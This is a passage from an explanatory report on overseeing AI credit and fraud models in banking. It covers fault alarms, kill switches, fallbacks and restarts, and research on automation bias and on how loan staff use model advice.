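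| 3 hours | 6 points | About 50% | 36 | One every 250 or so |
| 10 hours | 3.3 points | Over 99% | 120 | One every 740 or so |

These estimates assume that the lender checks once, at the end of each window, and looks only for rises. The three-hour alarm has an even chance of catching the fault because the rise that triggers it is the same size as the rise the fault causes.

The lender could make the one-hour alarm more sensitive by setting it at two standard errors, a rise of 6.9 points. The alarm would then catch the fault in about 40% of hours, but it would also go off by chance every four or five working days. Staff who get a false alarm every week may start to respond more slowly.

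Running several windows at once works better. If a severe fault pushed approvals to 80%, the one-hour alarm would almost certainly catch it, while the ten-hour alarm would pick up smaller shifts. The lender can also recalculate the ten-hour figure continuously from the latest 2,000 applications, instead of waiting for the end of the day. The smaller fault in this example would then typically set off the alarm after about five and a half hours and 66 wrong approvals. However, checking more often produces more false alarms, and approval rates also vary for reasons other than chance. For example, an advertising campaign may attract better-paid applicants. The lender should therefore set its limits from its own records and treat the formula as a minimum.

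### Watching the data as well as the decisions

Choosing a better figure to watch can help more than adjusting the alarm limit. Suppose the lender asks applicants to state their income, and the income calculated from their bank transactions is normally at least 20% higher than the stated income in 2% of cases. For 200 applications, the standard error is about one percentage point, so an alarm would go off at roughly 5%. If the fault raises the share to 10%, the lender will almost certainly know within the first hour, after 12 wrong approvals.

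Between July 2011 and September 2015, a faulty affordability calculator led the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to approve overdrafts for 9,577 people it would otherwise have refused, and to give another 1,152 a higher limit than it should have. ASIC's *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016), a statement by the Australian regulator of financial conduct, attributes this to a programming error that made the calculator ignore some applicants' declared expenses. The calculator entered their housing costs as zero and replaced their living costs with a benchmark that was sometimes much lower.

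Commonwealth Bank (2016) said the error affected fewer than 2% of its personal overdraft customers. An alarm on the overall approval rate could easily have missed a problem of that size. If the calculator had the error from its first day, the alarm would also have had no normal period for comparison. A simple check of the expenses customers declared against those the calculator used would have been much more likely to expose the error. ASIC's deputy chairman similarly called for ongoing monitoring to ensure that automated systems receive correct information.

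To catch slow faults, an alarm needs a fixed standard of comparison. Suppose the invented lender's approval rate rises by half a point a month as its model goes out of date. If the alarm compares each day with the previous month, it may never go off. If it compares each day with the rate recorded when the lender validated the model, the ten-hour alarm should go off after about seven months. Meghji, who runs a technology company and used to be chief innovation officer at a US bank regulator, discusses this kind of failure in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*. Meghji considers it worse than a sudden catastrophe, because a model can make thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months before anyone sees a pattern. A kill switch would work in such a case, but nobody would know to use it. Meghji therefore classes the problem as a failure of monitoring.

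### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger suspends the model as soon as a measurement crosses a limit. It works at 3 a.m., and the month's sales target doesn't influence it. But a six-point rise in approvals could come from a data fault or a successful advertising campaign, and the trigger can't distinguish between them. A person can open 20 files and find out, but if the cause is a data fault, the model will make more wrong approvals while they read.

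Automatic suspension therefore suits conditions that could hardly occur unless something were wrong, such as an empty income field in half of all applications or an identical score for everyone. A rise in approvals is more ambiguous, so it makes sense for that alarm to call a person. The lender can still limit the delay with a timer that suspends the model if nobody records a reason to keep it on within 30 minutes. A faulty model would wrongly approve about six applications in that time, but it would no longer keep running just because nobody answered the phone.

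The Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA (2018), expects British firms to have both manual and automated kill switches for algorithmic trading. It also expects them to keep an inventory of risk controls that records whether each control only sends an alert or changes how the algorithm trades, who receives the alert, and who may change the setting. These expectations don't apply to lending, but a lender could usefully copy the inventory. Otherwise, a manager tired of false alarms may raise the limit to 15 points without telling anyone, and the lender would only find out during the next fault.

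Staff should also be able to trigger a review. Suppose an underwriter finds two files in one morning in which the system counted savings transfers as earnings. Two errors are far too few to set off a statistical alarm, but they are good evidence of a fault because she can see how they happened. The procedure should let her call the person on duty directly and require an answer within, say, half an hour.

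### Who may stop the model

Suppose the three-hour alarm goes off at 11 a.m., after 36 wrong approvals. If the duty manager can suspend the model alone and spends 15 minutes checking files first, the total reaches 39. If only the head of credit can decide, and she is on a flight until 3 p.m., the total reaches 84. If a committee must decide and doesn't meet until 10 a.m. the next day, the total reaches 144. In the last case, three-quarters of the wrong approvals happen after the lender knows that something may be wrong, and a faster alarm would make little difference.

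Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, recommend giving a named person the power to stop a model, because a committee that shares responsibility tends to stall when speed matters. They believe few banks have settled who can stop their riskiest systems, what should prompt the decision and who will explain the failure to the regulator. Both work for Wolters Kluwer and cite its survey, which doesn't establish how many banks have settled these points, but their case for a named person is sound without it.

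A lender that operates every day needs a rota rather than one named person to decide on suspensions, with a deputy for each shift and a rule on how long to wait before calling the deputy. The person on duty also needs protection from blame. If the lender reprimands a manager for a suspension that turns out to be unnecessary, the next manager will wait for more evidence. The choice of manager also matters, because someone whose bonus depends on loan volume has a reason to hope the alarm is false. In trading, the PRA expects the risk management function, which is independent of the traders, to have authority to restrict an algorithm.

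The PRA also wants the kill-switch procedure to list what staff should consider when deciding whether to stop a model. Knight Capital's staff had no such list in 2012. For the invented lender, the list could fit on one page: how many applicants the fault affects each hour, whether that number is growing, whether the harm is reversible, and how well the fallback can handle the work.

### What decides the loans in the meantime

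The lender has 20 underwriters who can each assess three applications an hour. With the model off, they decide 60 applications an hour while 200 arrive, so the backlog grows by 140 an hour. After a ten-hour day, 1,400 applications are waiting. Clearing them would take the same staff about 23 more hours, even if no new applications arrived, and they would have to neglect the complicated cases they normally handle.

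To keep up, the lender would need 67 underwriters, or each of the 20 would have to decide ten cases an hour, leaving six minutes for a file that normally takes 20 minutes. Hurried staff could easily make more than 12 mistakes an hour, which would replace one fault with another.

An older scorecard, which would count as a substitute under the RBI's draft, could decide all 200 applications an hour if it doesn't depend on the same faulty data. It will usually be less accurate than the model that replaced it. Suppose tests on past applications show that it wrongly approves five more people an hour than the newer model does when working properly, and wrongly refuses ten more. Switching to the scorecard would cut the wrong approvals from 12 an hour to five, but ten creditworthy people an hour would be refused. The lender can only make this comparison if it has kept testing the scorecard on recent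 applicants, because figures from the year it retired the scorecard may no longer be accurate.

The bank can also pause lending. This prevents every wrong approval, but it leaves about 120 creditworthy applicants an hour without a loan, and some of them will go to a competitor.

| Arrangement | Decisions an hour | Waiting after ten hours | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model stays on | 200 | None | 12 wrong approvals an hour |
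| Underwriters only | 60 | 1,400 | Delay, and pressure on staff to hurry |
| Older scorecard only | 200 | None | Five extra wrong approvals and ten extra wrong refusals an hour |
| Pause, holding applications | None | 2,000 | Delay for everyone |

The best fallback here is probably to have the scorecard decide the 140 clearest cases each hour and send the 60 closest to its cut-off to the underwriters. This would use the underwriters' full capacity without creating a backlog, and they could correct some of the scorecard's mistakes in the cases where it is least reliable.

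The choice also depends on how long the repair will take. If engineers expect to restore the data by lunchtime, the lender can pause or rely on its underwriters, since a wait of several hours will harm few applicants. If the repair takes five days, underwriters working alone would build up a backlog of 7,000 applications, which would take all 20 of them nearly 12 working days to clear. The lender would therefore need the scorecard well before the repair is finished.

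### When stopping does more harm than the fault

Managers have good reasons to hesitate before stopping a model. Meghji warns that taking AI offline during payments or fraud screening, with no fallback, is itself an operational incident. He prefers graduated controls, in which a bank first slows the system, then restricts what it can do, then puts a person in the loop, and stops it completely only if these measures fail.

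For the invented lender, stopping the model could be better or worse than leaving it running. If underwriters are the only fallback, each hour of suspension prevents 12 wrong approvals and leaves 140 applicants waiting, or nearly 12 applicants for every wrong approval prevented. For a personal loan, stopping still seems right if the wait is a day or two, because five years of unaffordable repayments do much more damage than the delay. But if the fault caused only two wrong approvals an hour, switching to the older scorecard would make matters worse, because the scorecard causes five.

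The case for leaving a faulty model on is often stronger in fraud detection. Suppose a card fraud model normally catches 80 of every 100 fraudulent payments, and a fault reduces this to 60. If the fixed fallback rules catch only 30, suspending the model lets more fraud through. Suspension would make sense if the fault were also blocking thousands of honest customers. The right comparison is between the faulty model and the fallback, because the bank won't have a sound model until it fixes the fault.

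The objection is therefore correct for some faults, and it is also a reason to build a better fallback. Duffus and May say that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if management won't use it because critical processes would stop too. A lender with no fallback will always see stopping the model as more harmful than the fault.

Banks can also misjudge how much harm a fault does. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, used faulty calculations to decide which struggling borrowers could get mortgage modifications that would ease their terms. According to NAFCU, a trade body for US credit unions, the bank identified the error in 2013 but concluded that it did not hurt borrowers' chances, and did not reverse that conclusion until March 2018. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that the bank had wrongly denied thousands of modifications over at least seven years, and that some customers lost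 their homes to wrongful foreclosures. A better alarm wouldn't have helped after 2013, because the bank already knew about the error.

A decision to leave a faulty model running should expire. A lender might, for example, allow 24 hours, then stop the model unless a named manager renews the decision with new evidence. That evidence should include a sample of affected customers' files, reviewed by someone who had no part in the original decision.

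### Switches for a whole market

When a bank stops its own model, other banks can usually keep working. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) considered what might happen if AI agents at many trading firms went wrong together. If agents respond in the same way to the same events, they could make a market fall faster. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations of such behaviour. Breeden said this work could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide.

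She raised this as a question and announced no plan to build such a switch, although Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* may give a stronger impression. She was also talking about trading, where she said firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

Stopping a whole market makes a false alarm more harmful, because firms with sound models would have to stop as well. It also removes the simplest fallback, which is to use another firm. Lending could have a milder form of this problem even without a market-wide switch. If ten lenders buy the same supplier's model and suspend it on the same day, an applicant who can't get a decision from one may not get one from the others. When discussing cyber attacks, Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption,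 as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. Such a fallback would be much harder to arrange for credit decisions than for cash withdrawals, because each lender has its own rules about whom to accept.

### Rehearsing the stop

A rehearsal can show whether a plan's estimates are right. The PRA expects trading firms to assess their kill switches periodically, including how fast the procedure works. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, went further in American Banker: "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." Production means the live system that serves customers. Testing on a copy is safer, but the copy may lack a forgotten spreadsheet or a recently added connection.

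The invented lender could begin by having staff talk through a fault in a meeting, then suspend the model for an hour on a quiet morning. If 200 applications arrive, the underwriters should be able to decide 60, leaving 140 for the model to process when it comes back. The lender should time how long the duty manager takes to answer and how long faulty scores would have kept reaching customers after the order to stop. It should also count the underwriters' decisions, because staff who rarely assess a loan from the beginning may manage two an hour instead of three. The backlog would then grow by 160 an hour instead of 140, and the plan would need changing.

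An announced rehearsal tests the equipment better than it tests judgement, because everyone knows the right answer is to stop the model. The lender can test judgement by giving a duty manager an ambiguous alarm and a set of sample files, and asking what they would do. In some of these exercises, the alarm should have an innocent explanation, such as an advertising campaign, so that staff don't learn to stop the model every time. An unannounced call at 2 a.m. is a simple way to find out whether the rota works.

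### Telling customers and the supervisor

More of the Wolters Kluwer respondents chose regulatory reporting as their weakest area than chose kill switches. Reporting is difficult partly because a supervisor will want to hear from the bank before the bank knows much. A short first report can give the time the fault began, the products it affects, what the bank has stopped and what is making the decisions now, and the bank can send the numbers later. The procedure should name the person who sends this report and list the legal deadlines in each country where the bank lends, so that nobody has to research them during an incident.

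The invented lender stopped its model at 11.15 a.m., after approving about 429 people, including 39 it should have refused but can't yet identify. Reviewing all 429 by hand would occupy its 20 underwriters for about seven hours, just when it needs them for new applications. A quicker approach is to hold any money that hasn't gone out, repair the data, and rescore the morning's 650 applications with the repaired model. The underwriters then need to review only the applications whose results changed. This requires the inputs and model version for every decision, which Meghji thinks a bank should be able to produce on demand.

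Customers need different messages depending on what happened to them. People in the queue need to know when to expect a decision and how to ask for priority if waiting would cost them, for example, a deposit on a van. People with a wrongly approved loan need a call from someone who can offer a remedy, such as cancelling the loan without charge or lowering the repayments. Commonwealth Bank told ASIC that it would write off about A$2.5 million in overdraft balances, far more than the A$180,000 it paid in penalties.

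### Approving the restart

The pressure to restart a model grows with the backlog, so the lender should write down its conditions for a restart in advance. The PRA expects a trading algorithm to stay off until a person restarts it, and it expects the procedure to identify who has that authority. At a lender, that person should be neither the engineer who made the repair nor the manager responsible for sales.

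That person needs evidence about the particular fault. If the repaired model approves close to 60% of a day's applications, that is reassuring but weak evidence, because chance could hide a remaining error of two or three points. Rescoring files in which underwriters have established the true income is more convincing. The electrician's file, for example, should now show £2,600 a month. Rescoring a few dozen such files, including some from customers the fault never affected, would also show whether the repair had broken something else.

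If the alarms compare each day with recent averages, the lender must remove the faulty hours from those averages, or a 66% approval rate will count as partly normal. The lender should also process the backlog separately from new applications, so that a rush of old cases doesn't hide a change in the new ones. For the first few days, it can set tighter alarm limits and accept more false alarms, because staff are already watching the model closely.

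Some repairs don't work, so the restart plan should include a date, perhaps four weeks after the suspension, by which the lender must either restore the model or deactivate it. Without that date, the lender could spend years deciding loans with an old scorecard it meant to use for a few days.

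## Why staff approve model outputs, and what experiments in lending found

Alarms on a model's averages miss faults that affect only a few customers, so a bank also relies on its underwriters to notice when the model is wrong about an individual applicant. Underwriters in a busy office may have understandable reasons to approve the model's recommendation anyway. In lending experiments, people have also rejected good advice, and some used their discretion in ways that cost the lender money or treated applicants unfairly.

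### How an underwriter stops checking

Parasuraman and Manzey gave the classic account of automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. They argued that the bias depends heavily on attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well, and each day without a problem gives them a reason to check it less. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

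From an underwriter's own experience, checking a model's outputs can seem like a waste of time. Suppose she handles 24 files a day and the model is wrong on about 1% of them. She will meet an error about once every four days, and there is a better than one-in-three chance that the next 100 files contain none. If a full check adds 15 minutes to each file, there is about one error for every 25 hours she spends checking. She also rarely hears about the errors she misses, because a bad loan takes months to fail and the collections team then deals with it.

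Her targets may not leave time for it anyway. Say she has 20 minutes for each file and spends eight on bank statements. Her manager then doubles the target, which leaves ten minutes. She still has to check the applicant's identity and fill in the required fields, but she can skip the statements because the model has already calculated a monthly income from them. In the electrician's case, only the statements would have shown her the transfers from savings.

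An underwriter who has already seen the score may not judge a file independently, even if she reads all of it. Anchoring is people's tendency to start from a number they have been given and adjust too little. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with more than an 8% chance of falling seriously behind. Without the score, the underwriter would estimate the electrician's risk at 10%. But she has seen the model's estimate of 4%, so when she notices the savings transfers, she raises it only to 6% and approves the loan. Her notes would mention the transfers, so nobody reading them would think she had ignored the evidence. The score can also change how she reads ambiguous facts. For example, a 15% score could lead her to treat a late phone bill as a warning when she would have dismissed it as an oversight at 4%.

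Overriding a model often takes more work than accepting its output. A bank has good reason to ask for a written explanation and a manager's approval for each override, because it needs to learn from overrides and stop favouritism. But if agreeing takes one click and overriding takes ten minutes, an underwriter with ten minutes for each file falls one file behind every time she disagrees with the model.

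A loan officer who overrides the model is blamed if the loan goes bad, whereas the model is blamed if she followed it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people who follow a biased algorithm do not necessarily feel guilty about it. Their explanation is that responsibility seems to pass to the person or system that gave the direction.

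Fatigue makes the easiest option more attractive. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied 26,501 credit applications that officers at a major bank had decided. The officers approved fewer around midday than early or late in the day, which Baer and Schnall interpreted as tired people falling back on the default, which was to refuse. They inferred fatigue from the time of day, so differences in the cases that reached officers at noon could explain some of the pattern. The study did not involve AI, but once a model's recommendation is on the screen, agreeing with it is the easiest option. A tired underwriter may then accept a recommendation to approve a bad loan as readily as one to refuse a good loan.

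Over a longer period, she may lose the ability to do the work herself. The evidence for this is better in medicine than in banking. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of the earlier examinations and 22% of the later ones. The study was observational, so some other change over the same months may have caused the drop. Still, an underwriter who has relied on the model's income figure for years could similarly lose the ability to tell wages from transfers.

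Laux and Ruschemeier note that technical, psychological, social and normative causes of automation bias interact. For instance, when higher targets leave staff with less time, they override the model less often. Their manager sees the overrides fall, concludes that the model has improved, and raises the targets again.

### The European Commission's experiment with 1,411 professionals

Gaudeul and colleagues also ran their own experiment for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, to test whether people who oversee an AI would stop it from discriminating. The participants were professionals in banking and human resources (HR), but the loans were part of a game.

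First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. Each received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30. The loan grew to 300 tokens, and the applicants then chose how many to give back, returning 108 on average. They also added up numbers against the clock, so that the HR professionals had a task to hire them for.

The researchers trained two AI models on the lending results and two on the sums. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

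In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals and 706 HR professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair AI and a third from the generic AI. The advice showed a grade for each relevant characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on theirs would not. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

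Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The table gives the banking results, in tokens repaid on each loan of 100.

| Advice | Repaid by the applicants the bankers chose | Repaid by the applicants the AI recommended |
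|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Whether or not they had advice, the bankers did about as well as if they had chosen at random. Those who had the generic AI would have earned about ten more tokens per loan by following it. That gap may be somewhat too large, because the researchers didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, their conference paper on the same experiment, that this may exaggerate how well the models would do with new applicants.

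Although the professionals mostly decided for themselves, the advice shifted their choices slightly in the direction of its bias. Across both professions, people with the generic AI chose Italians less often than people without advice did. People without advice slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. But German professionals still favoured Germans when they had the fair AI. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

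EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) reported that human overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. A later article from the same team, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), is less clear. It says that overseers are just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers made it fair. This is accurate but sounds like automation bias, and a reader could easily miss that the professionals followed neither AI much. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

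This result is compatible with the account of the loan office above, because the experiment left out nearly everything that makes an underwriter stop checking. The professionals made only 12 decisions, too few to make them tired or bored. They had never seen the AI get anything right, and they got no feedback. Choosing against its advice took one click and needed no explanation, and no manager was waiting for them to finish. Each decision was between two strangers described by six characteristics, with no bank statement in which a careful person could find a mistake. The experiment is good evidence of how experienced people treat an unfamiliar adviser, but weak evidence of how they treat one they have used for three years.

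The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, but the professionals still rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one and gave its advice the same weight. This result does carry over to the office, at least in part. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and in this experiment a clear warning about a different flaw had no visible effect on how much people relied on the system. How much people said they had relied on the AI also bore no relation to how often they followed it, so a bank would learn very little from a staff survey.

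Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A bank can't count on such people to resist a model whose bias matches the bank's policy. The interviewees were more willing to use AI to analyse data than to guide a decision, and trusted it least with impressions from an interview. They also complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well, and wanted to know when they were supposed to override the AI.

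### Experiments with people recruited online

Green and Chen had already found that people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, though their participants were not bank staff. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read short profiles of loan applicants or criminal defendants and estimated how likely each applicant was to repay the loan, or each defendant to break the terms of release before trial. Some also saw a model's estimate, which Green and Chen presented in several ways.

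Some ways of presenting the model's estimate improved people's predictions. But under all of them, participants couldn't judge the model's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the model more when it was right than when it was wrong. This last failure matters most for a sign-off, because an underwriter who follows 90% of good advice and 90% of bad advice looks cooperative in the statistics but provides no useful check on the model.

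*Disparate Interactions*, a companion study from the same year, dealt only with defendants. Participants made worse predictions than the model even when they could see its prediction, and the model led them to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. The model gave the same kind of number in each case, so the disparity came from how people used it. Testing a credit model for fairness would not reveal this kind of problem.

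In 2021 Green and Chen published an experiment with 2,140 people, some of whom decided whether the government should lend money to an applicant. Seeing a risk estimate made them more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the summary of a talk by Chen, describes a similar increase in risk aversion. The estimate draws attention to the chance of default, while nothing on the screen shows how much a loan would help the applicant, so even an accurate score can tilt the decision against lending.

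People on Mechanical Turk have no training in credit and no career to protect, so these results alone would be weak evidence about underwriters. The JRC experiment makes one finding more believable, because professionals also gave good and bad advisers the same weight. It did not test the effect on caution, so it doesn't support that finding.

### Lenders who could adjust the model

In *Machine plus man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta came to a more favourable view of human judgement by studying people who lent their own firms' money. They worked with a company that supplies credit scores to other businesses. These businesses gave trade credit, letting customers buy goods now and pay later, up to a limit, and most of them weren't banks.

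*Machine + Man* (2019), an earlier draft, describes the experiment. The lenders relied on the company's model for their monthly credit decisions. Costello and colleagues designed a slider for the company's software and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the lenders, who could use it to move the model's result up or down to reflect their own views. Suppose the model recommends a limit of $50,000 for a builder's merchant, and the lender has heard that the merchant's largest customer is about to close. The lender can lower the limit to $30,000 and keep the rest of the model's analysis.

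*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) found that when lenders departed from the recommended limit, larger falls in late payment and larger sales orders followed. If judgement had only made lenders more cautious, late payment might have fallen, but orders would probably have fallen too. The improvement in both suggests that lenders were moving limits in the right direction for the right customers.

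Costello and colleagues assigned access to the slider at random, but the lenders chose when to use it. The result therefore applies to changes that lenders made because they thought they knew something. It does not show that they would have done well if required to sign off every recommendation, including the hundreds on which they had no particular opinion. The lenders also had more reason to care than an underwriter usually does, because a supplier that misjudges a customer loses its own goods.

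### When human discretion makes lending worse

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment at a large car lender in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits on loans and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. That means about 932 defaults on loans the algorithm underwrote for every 1,000 on the same number underwritten by people. Slides of the same name describe the lender as one of the ten largest in its market.

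At this lender, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on the usual division of work, in which the model handles the easy cases and refers the hard ones to staff.

Incentives may be part of the explanation. The gap was wider around underwriting thresholds with a high potential for agency conflict, where an employee's interests differ from the lender's. An underwriter who gets a bonus for volume, or wants to stay on good terms with a car dealer, has a reason to help a borderline applicant qualify. The slides cite earlier work by Berg and colleagues, which found that loan officers have incentives to manipulate the recorded facts to get applications approved. The power to override a bank's model gives such employees another way to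 get them approved.

The experiment compared people's decisions with an algorithm's, and did not test people who had the algorithm's advice. It also covered only car loans at one lender. But it was a randomised test with real money, and it casts doubt on the assumption that a final human check is always a safeguard.

People can reject correct advice without any bad motive. In their review of earlier research, Gaudeul and colleagues note that people commonly do this because they want to keep a sense of control or don't understand how the algorithm reached its result. In a loan office, a recent mistake could easily have the same effect. Suppose the underwriter who found the savings transfers starts to distrust every high income the model reports. In the next 100 files, she catches four of the five wrong recommendations but also overturns ten of the 95 correct ones. The bank makes 11 mistakes,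 compared with five if she had approved every recommendation.

Discretion can also reintroduce prejudice. When the JRC's professionals overrode the fair AI, they did so partly in favour of the kind of applicant they had said they preferred. They also followed the generic AI more when it favoured the same kind of applicant they did. Researchers call this selective adherence, and Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten and colleagues in which police officers similarly trusted advice that confirmed what they already thought. An underwriter could have an ordinary override rate while accepting the model's outputs on applicants she distrusts and questioning its outputs on applicants she likes.

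### When loan officers know something the model doesn't

A lender in Zhejiang, in eastern China, makes loans to small businesses, typically of several hundred thousand yuan each. According to the presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made them after seeing the AI's recommendations.

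Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, used the lender's records to study what officers added in the last of these arrangements. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when the decision drew on more soft information (knowledge that doesn't fit into a standard data field), and less where there were agency problems. *AI-assisted Lending*, a discussion of the study, lists the kinds of soft information in officers' written comments, including business prospects, family support, explanations of a lawsuit or a cash-flow gap, and referrals.

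This helps explain why the Zhejiang lender and the car lender had different results. An officer who has heard why a shop's takings collapsed in March has evidence that the model lacks, while an underwriter who rereads the same credit file as the model mostly has the same evidence and is less able to weigh it. The comparison is loose, because Chen and colleagues analysed records rather than running an experiment. The Zhejiang lender also used its three arrangements in very different years for Chinese small businesses, with the pandemic in the middle, so comparing profits between periods would prove little.

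The electrician's underwriter has less information than the model if she sees only the score and the recorded income of £3,500, but reading the bank statements would show her something the model got wrong. The value of human judgement in such a case depends largely on whether the underwriter looks at new information.

Two field experiments suggest that bank staff don't have to make decisions worse. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes one by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Because the improvement came from changing how the officers worked, it is a reason to redesign the sign-off, but not evidence that an ordinary sign-off is effective.

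In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give its customers investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a human adviser together. Giving the adviser the final say did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it, though apparently not because they believed the adviser had improved it. This should worry a bank whose staff approve everything, because customers who hear that a person has looked at their case may trust the result more, even if that person only clicked a button.

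The table sets out who took part in the studies of credit decisions, since the people and the stakes differ so much.

| Study | Who decided | Real credit? | What human judgement did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 705 banking and 706 HR professionals | No | Barely used the advice, and earned less than it would have |
| Green and Chen | People recruited online | No | Gave good and bad advice similar weight |
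| Costello and colleagues | Businesses giving trade credit | Yes | Changes to limits preceded fewer late payments and larger orders |
| *Rise of the Machines* | Underwriters at a car lender | Yes | Lower profits and more defaults than the algorithm |
| Chen and colleagues | Loan officers at a Chinese lender | Yes | Added more profit where they had soft information |
| ASU News | Loan officers | Yes | Improved when encouraged to question the AI |

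### Fraud alerts and advice in sentences

None of this applies directly to staff who investigate fraud or money laundering. Most of the alerts they see are false, so they get into the habit of closing them, which means disagreeing with the model. An analyst who has closed 95 of the last 100 alerts may close the next one just as quickly, even if it shows a real criminal moving money. Parasuraman and Manzey described the same mechanism, in which attention falls because nothing ever seems to happen, but a manager watching for too much agreement with the model would miss it. Analysts also make omission errors, because they only look at payments the model has flagged.

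Written summaries from language models seem likely to increase automation bias, though the lending experiments above don't test this. The professionals in the JRC experiment saw grades, and the lenders in the slider experiment saw a recommended limit. A bank might now give its underwriters a summary that describes the electrician as having "stable earnings of £3,500 a month" and explains why the loan is affordable. The faulty figure would then read as if someone had checked it. Disagreeing with a coherent paragraph is also harder than disagreeing with a number, because the underwriter has to find the sentence that is wrong rather than just have a different number in mind. However, a good summary could help her by citing the page of the bank statement where each figure came from.

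### What people and AI achieve together on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined many such results in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier studies. It covered 106 experiments from many fields that had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, small but unlikely to be due to chance. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying a case. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains.

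Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The people were also poor at judging when to trust the AI, so their involvement lowered accuracy. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who knew birds well could also tell when the AI was likely to be right.

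Most of a credit underwriter's work resembles the hotel review task, because she is making a decision and a good scoring model will usually predict repayment better than she can. The JRC experiment, which took place around the time the meta-analysis stopped collecting studies, had a worse result than the meta-analysis's average, since its bankers gained nothing from the advice. The Zhejiang officers are more like the bird experts, at least with borrowers they have talked to.

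Vaccaro and colleagues set a demanding standard: a person and an AI working together succeed only if they beat the better of the two working alone. But a bank can't always choose the better of the two, because the law or its own policy may require a person to decide. The fair comparison is then with that person working alone, and people did better on average with the AI than without it.

A more serious problem with applying such averages to oversight is that the experiments mostly measure accuracy while the AI is working as its designers intended. Banks also employ reviewers to catch failures, such as a broken transaction feed that suddenly makes the model wrong about hundreds of customers. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy in 51 ordinary weeks of the year could still be worth having if she catches such a failure in the remaining week. But Parasuraman and Manzey's account suggests that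 she is least likely to be checking carefully after a long period in which checking has rarely found an error.

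## Designing a sign-off in which staff judge for themselves

A lender can help its underwriters stay alert by changing their work, but not just by telling them to pay attention. It can send them fewer files, ask for their findings before showing them the model's score, and make disagreeing with the model no harder than agreeing. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly outside banking. Some popular ones, including written explanations, can make people more likely to follow a model without making them better at spotting its errors.

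### Choosing the cases

Kandikatla and Radeljić match the form of oversight to the risk of a whole system. A lender also has to choose which cases within one system need a person, because a credit model may produce 2,000 recommendations a day. Wei You Pan of MongoDB, writing in The Business Times, would choose by the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether the bank can reverse the decision, and how uncertain the decision is. He thinks a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may need human judgement, while an agent assembling documents may not. These four factors are sensible, but they are a vendor's opinion and he gives no data to support them.

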